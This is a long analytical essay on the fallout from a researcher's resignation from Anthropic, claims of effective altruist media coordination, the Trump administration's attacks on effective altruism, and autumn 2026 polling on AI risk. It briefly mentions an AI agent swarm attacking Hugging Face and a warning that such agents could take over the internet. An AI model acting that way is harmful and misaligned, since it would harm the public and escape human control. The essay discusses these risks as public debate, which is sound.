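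Many people who read Coxon's posts were in the same position as the students without a map. SmarterArticles describes someone reading the news, mentioning it to whoever was in the room, and then asking a chatbot to draft an email. This isn't necessarily inconsistent. Giving up chatbots does almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so someone who can't think of a better response may reasonably keep using them.

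Others filled the gap by urging people to call their representatives. That is a fairly small request, and the YouTube video about emailing politicians showed that some people will contact them if someone makes it easy. Coxon could have added a link. But he may have been right to concentrate on researchers, because a few hundred of them refusing to work could slow a company more than thousands of emails would.

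### Whether effective altruists staged the publicity

A week after the resignation, Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, offered a different account in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argues that Coxon was a committed "doomer" before he worked on AI, that he joined the AI companies to change them from within, and that he then chose the best moment to go public with help from an effective altruist network.

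In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics through technology. The college has reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. The Capital Research Center says that in 2022 Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main funder. Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip" because the records no longer seem to be public. According to Goertzel, Coxon has said he hopes to do work similar to Kokotajlo's, explaining to the public what the next few years may look like.

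The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. Coxon had clearly prepared the announcement. paddo thinks this was an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees on when to publish it, and points out that AI companies coordinate their own announcements too.

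None of this shows that anyone directed Coxon. A scholarship in 2022 is weak evidence of a plan for 2026, and Dustin Moskovitz of Good Ventures was an early investor in Anthropic, the company Coxon attacked. An organised network would also have wanted the July letter and the 2025 call for a prohibition to spread, but neither spread as widely as Coxon's post. Preparation may have helped people notice the post in its first hour, but it can't explain 169 million views.

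Coxon doesn't appear to have responded. According to paddo, nobody had answered the claims about funding by 13 September. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt, so the two disagree mainly about how Coxon came to hold his views. If Goertzel's facts are right, they contradict one popular version of the story, in which an ordinary programmer looked at what he was building and suddenly became afraid.

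## The US government's attack on effective altruism and the polls that followed

On 14 September 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, President Donald Trump wrote on social media that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". The same week, the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Senior officials were blaming effective altruism, which hardly anyone had heard of, for a fear that most Americans shared, according to that month's polls. Some journalists suggested that the campaign had backfired, but the polls can't show whether it did.

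### What Trump and his officials said

Trump was answering the heads of AI companies as much as he was answering Coxon. Two days earlier, Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for slower development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman agreed that slowing down would be worth it. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), Trump replied that AI needed no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

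In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump added AI to a list of supposed hoaxes that already included climate change and the Russia investigation. Later that day, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a live interview and assured an audience of technology executives over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

Other officials attacked effective altruism by name. The "Americanism" post came from the account of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, described groups linked to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. He and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the alarm about AI was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the election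 and competition from open-source AI. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, wrote that the administration was portraying effective altruists as the enemy.

A week later, a memo by a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House began to circulate there. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes its claim that the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". An Agence France-Presse story on eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), later called it "a White House memo", which makes it sound more official than it was.

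Nolan and Forlini quote one of the harshest lines, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's complaint about "sanctimonious rhetoric", beside the September posts, but he wrote it in late February. He was angry that Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. In the full post, which *Department of War* reproduces on the EA Forum, he also accuses the company of "defective altruism". So in a dispute over who decides how the military may use AI, the administration was already using the movement's name as an insult months before the argument about extinction.

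Trump sounded milder in November and began to admit that AI had risks to manage, but his policy hardly changed. Early that month Reuters reported that he had said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

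### The officials' reasons

Trump's main argument was that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. A country that slows down alone may well lose its lead, but Altman had asked for the government's help with international coordination, which is meant to solve that problem. Officials can reasonably doubt that China would keep its word, but that would be a reason to reject coordination whether or not the danger is real.

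Nolan and Forlini write that the administration also feared a slowdown could bring down the stock market, which AI companies' shares had lifted. Stocks did slip on the morning of Trump's posts. A market fall, too, would be a cost of slowing down and has no bearing on whether people can keep control of AI.

Trump's question about the company heads is a good one, but it weakens his own argument. If the regulation they want would ruin them, asking for it is evidence that they mean what they say. The regulation would not ruin them if they are exaggerating to attract customers or to get rules that favour them. Trump also boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the danger is a hoax.

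Sacks is right that people linked to effective altruism fund much of the work on AI safety, including policy work. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in the conservative student paper the *Stanford Review*, makes the same charge at greater length. It describes a "premeditated effort" by political committees, charities, research groups and advocates to win public support for a slowdown.

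But people who want a law normally plan, raise money and look for public support, and so do their opponents. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from technology investors and executives. To show that the warnings are a "psyop", Sacks would need evidence that the people giving them don't believe them, and their funding doesn't show that. Effective altruist money also doesn't explain why Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, called for a slowdown too.

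### Whether the memo describes effective altruists correctly

The memo's comparisons are well chosen, because each starts from something some effective altruists do. "Foreigners over citizens" is the closest to the truth. Effective altruists try to count every life equally, and because saving a life costs much less in a poor country, a lot of their money goes abroad. They don't prefer foreigners, but a voter who thinks Americans should help other Americans first has a real disagreement with them, which explanation is unlikely to remove.

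"Shrimp over families" misdescribes the movement. Some effective altruists work on shrimp welfare, but respondents to the movement's 2024 survey wanted to spend less on all animals combined than on helping people in the near term. They wanted about a third of the resources to go to longtermist causes, so "future hypothetical people over the living" describes one wing of the movement but not the average member. It is also a poor description of the concern about AI, because AI could threaten people alive today.

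The memo's last comparison is with "possible machine minds". A few effective altruists do study whether AI systems could suffer. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes tools for better reasoning, had asked people about 16 concerns with AI, and AI suffering worried them least. The comparison was therefore a good way to make the movement look ridiculous, whether or not the author knew about the survey.

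The memo also says that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". This is largely fair as history, since the movement funded and staffed much of early AI safety. But the memo does not mention that most of the people in September's news had built AI systems or run the companies that sell them.

### What naming a small group does to a debate

The slogan replaces the question of whether AI could escape human control with a choice between "Americanism" and "effective altruism." People can make that choice based on whose side they are on, without thinking about AI. The question about control is harder because answering it requires thinking about how companies train AI and how well they can test it.

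People often judge policies by who supports them. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students a welfare policy and told them which party backed it. Democrats supported even a harsh policy, and Republicans even a generous one, if they believed their party did. Most of them thought they had judged the policy on its merits. Later work by the political scientist John Bullock found that the party's position matters less when people get a detailed description of the policy. Few people have read a detailed description of the argument about AI, so the public may be unusually likely to judge it by who supports it.

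So few Americans knew the name that it could not have frightened many people by itself. If the slogan had an effect, it was probably because Trump's supporters learned from it that he and the Pentagon were against these people. A Republican who worries about AI may then hesitate to say so to friends, like the oil refinery worker whom Kahan and colleagues imagined expressing alarm about climate change.

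Naming a group also attracts its other enemies. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, responded to Trump in the left-wing magazine *The Nation* by arguing that the movement's excesses were far worse than its pessimism about AI. Three weeks later, Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, accused the movement in *The New Republic* of helping Silicon Valley's rich justify hoarding wealth. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy". These critics disagree with Trump about nearly everything else, and some of their complaints may be fair, but people who had been arguing about AI in early September were now arguing about a charity movement.

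On the other hand, the movement got a great deal of attention, including the cover of *The Economist*. Zachary Robinson, who leads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told Agence France-Presse that "people are curious to learn about us now", and he was pleased with attendance at the movement's New York conference in October. Some of the people newly reading about effective altruism presumably liked what they found, but nobody has measured how many.

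### How effective altruists answered

The movement had no spokesperson. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no leader, but he admitted that as a result "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Olvera complained in October that much of the movement was not speaking up.

Those who did speak mostly said there is more to effective altruism than AI. Olvera listed some of its lesser-known work, such as helping to ban the pesticides that people in poor farming countries most often use to kill themselves. Singer wrote that he was not a doomer and that AI could go well, but effective altruists had been right to warn about it a decade ago. Robinson said it would be wrong to equate the movement with AI safety, because global health has received "much more money than AI" for many years.

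Robinson's claim about money is right about the past but becoming outdated, because spending on AI safety has been catching up. Someone who checks the figures may conclude that the movement is playing down its largest growing cause. It would be safer to say that effective altruists spend heavily on both, and to defend both.

Anthropic's leaders instead denied belonging to the movement. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, well before the campaign, "I don't identify with that terminology." The philosopher Amanda Askell, an early employee, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has also insisted that he isn't a member, although the Agence France-Presse story calls him a key figure in the movement's early days. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading effective altruist who used to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic.

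The denials may well be sincere. Effective altruism has no membership list, people drift away from it, and a company with thousands of customers has little reason to adopt any movement's label. But the denials sound evasive because they are about labels, while most listeners want to know about influence. Critics who distrust the company aren't persuaded. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization", and the memo's author drew the Amodeis' connections as "The Anthropic knot". The company could give a better answer by describing the friendships, the marriage and the early funding plainly, then saying where it now disagrees with the movement.

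The renaming of Open Philanthropy is a different case. It became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, ten months before the "Americanism" post, and said it wanted a name that suited its work with more donors. The old name didn't mention effective altruism, so dropping it hid nothing. A reader who learns that a group's funder recently changed its name may still be suspicious, and *Axios* and other outlets now have to give both names.

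Many people in AI safety had been distancing themselves from effective altruism for years. Olvera says many would rather not be called "AI safety" either. Those who joined because of AI are being accurate when they say "I'm not an effective altruist."

Some also distance themselves from effective altruism for substantive reasons. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies to hold them back and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that humanists should lead instead. Sacks, by contrast, thinks effective altruists are trying to hold those companies back. Both can find good examples, because some effective altruists work at Anthropic and others want governments to stop it.

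### What Americans told pollsters

Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about AI that autumn. The table covers polls for Politico, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026); for CBS News, in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026); by Quinnipiac University, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); and by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The table closely paraphrases the questions.

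| Poll | Date | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September (2,064 adults, online) | How great is the risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Politico | Same poll | Is AI good enough, so that development should pause, or should it continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Are you worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most are |
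| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac | Same poll | Which concerns you more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it? | 52% people, 33% agents |
| Quinnipiac | Same poll | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | 3% a lot, 21% some |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

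One sensible person could give all the popular answers in these polls, even though some of them seem to conflict with one another and with the June poll, in which only 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction. A nurse who thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI will destroy humanity might call that a moderate risk, which puts her in Politico's 63%, and say she is somewhat concerned about human survival, which puts her in Quinnipiac's 73%. In June she would have said that extinction was unlikely, because she puts the chance at only one in ten. She might also worry more about terrorists using a chatbot than about a chatbot acting on its own.

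Poll results depend heavily on the exact wording. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is easy to agree with. In March, YouGov had asked whether people were concerned that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race, and only 41% were. The polls also differed in date and subject, since YouGov asked about technology in general, but a question about what could happen will draw more concern than one about what will happen. The Future of Life Institute (2025) added a condition to its question. Half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would seriously harm humanity "if developed without proper safeguards", which leaves open how likely they thought it was with safeguards.

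A year before the Politico poll, Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) also reported a figure of 63%, but this was the share who believed that people could use AI dangerously in the next few years, for example to develop weapons or to blackmail users. The Politico figure measured fear of extinction, so the two figures together don't show that opinion stayed the same.

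The answers a poll offers also affect its results. Politico's pollsters offered a choice between a pause and continued development, and 48% chose the pause. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac's offered four options. Only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Politico's poll had no option to slow down, so many people who wanted that presumably chose the pause, which would explain the higher figure. CBS News' finding that most Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it fits this explanation.

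About half of the people in the Politico poll thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe their own warnings, and 26% thought they were marketing their products. Only 24% of Quinnipiac's respondents trusted those leaders. These results are also consistent, because people can believe a warning is sincere without trusting the person who gives it.

### Differences between the parties

Worry about AI crossed party lines before the campaign. Clearer Thinking had found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, the later one from June and July. Annenberg reported that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little about AI.

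By the autumn, Democrats and Republicans differed clearly, although many on both sides were still worried. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 60% of Trump's. In the AP-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Republicans were also more likely to consider competition with China highly important.

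According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Trump may have contributed to this split by keeping conservatives from following liberals, but two data points three years apart can't show when the two groups diverged. Democrats and Republicans were already divided, 46% to 37%, on the March question about technology ending the human race, six months before the "Americanism" post. Liberals may also have come to distrust AI because they distrust the president who promotes it.

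### How much the issue weighs with people

None of the figures in the table measure salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when nobody has prompted them to think about it. A person can tell a pollster that AI threatens human survival but not think about it otherwise. In the June poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues.

Polls that ask whether AI is important give a very different impression. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This result is useful to a politician choosing a position on AI, but it doesn't show that anyone will base their vote on it, because respondents could call every goal important. In Australia, Minderoo (2026) asked 2,010 adults about ten issues, nearly all related to technology. AI was very or moderately important to 68% of them but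 ranked eighth, while digital privacy ranked first with 87%.

People's most immediate worries are also more ordinary than extinction. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that in April, 63% of American voters thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation. A Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press about its October poll brought up *The Terminator*, but his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

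The June figure predates Coxon's posts, the company heads' calls for a slowdown and Trump's reply, so AI may matter much more to voters now. Jain warned in June that opinion could move quickly once a danger stopped being theoretical, and compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it.

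### Whether the campaign backfired

Nolan and Forlini wrote on 23 September that anti-AI feeling "seems to have grown" since the campaign began, and cited the Politico poll. The poll can't support this, because its interviews ran from 13 to 15 September and Trump posted on the 14th. Some people had answered before he posted, and few of the others can have had time to react. The pollsters would also need an earlier result from the same question to show growth.

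Quinnipiac's September poll repeated a question from its March survey, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, little changed from March. This is weak evidence that neither the warnings nor the campaign had a dramatic effect. The question was about daily life, and people can become more afraid of extinction while still finding chatbots useful at work.

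A poll figure can also stay steady because two changes cancel out. Suppose Coxon, Amodei and the summer's hacks made 6% of Americans newly worried, and Trump's posts reassured another 6%. A pollster would find no change and might conclude that the campaign had failed, although it had worked. If worry instead rose by 6 points, Trump might have caused the rise by drawing attention to the subject, or he might have kept it from reaching 10 points.

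Polls abroad are another reason to be careful about attributing any increase in American worry about AI to the campaign against effective altruism. Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that the share of Australians who think AI's risks outweigh its benefits had risen from 52% in 2024 to 64%. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), 25% of 3,543 people saw a risk of human extinction from AI within twenty years, up from 20% in 2023. In Britain, King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in April 2026 and found that 41% were afraid of AI and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity. If worry about AI is growing in several countries, some of any increase in the United States would probably have happened without the campaign.

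In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but this doesn't settle how they saw the government's attack on effective altruism. Few of them were probably thinking about a slogan on a Pentagon account. Trump was unpopular in general that autumn, and people who dislike a president tend to dislike his record on most subjects.

A survey experiment could give a better answer. Researchers could randomly split people into three groups and show the first Trump's argument about China, the second the same argument with the line about effective altruism added, and the third nothing. Comparing the first two groups would show whether naming the movement helped the administration by making people less worried about AI or backfired by making them more worried. The researchers should report Republicans separately, since the line was mainly for them and an overall average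 could hide a drop in their worry if Democrats reacted against it.

### Polls about effective altruism itself

Poll questions about AI don't measure what people think of effective altruists. Singer's claim that most people familiar with the movement's principles support it comes from a report in *The Economist* on 1 October. If the claim is right, the attacks had not made most informed people hostile. But few people who already understood effective altruism would change their minds because of a post on X.

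The most useful people to survey are those who first heard of effective altruism from the Pentagon, the memo or the *New York Post*, which called it a "wacky cult". Using Rethink Priorities' checks, researchers could find out how many there are and whether they can say anything about the movement beyond its name. But they would need to stop counting a mention of a scandal as good evidence of awareness, or someone who knew only that the movement "puts shrimp before families" might count as well informed.
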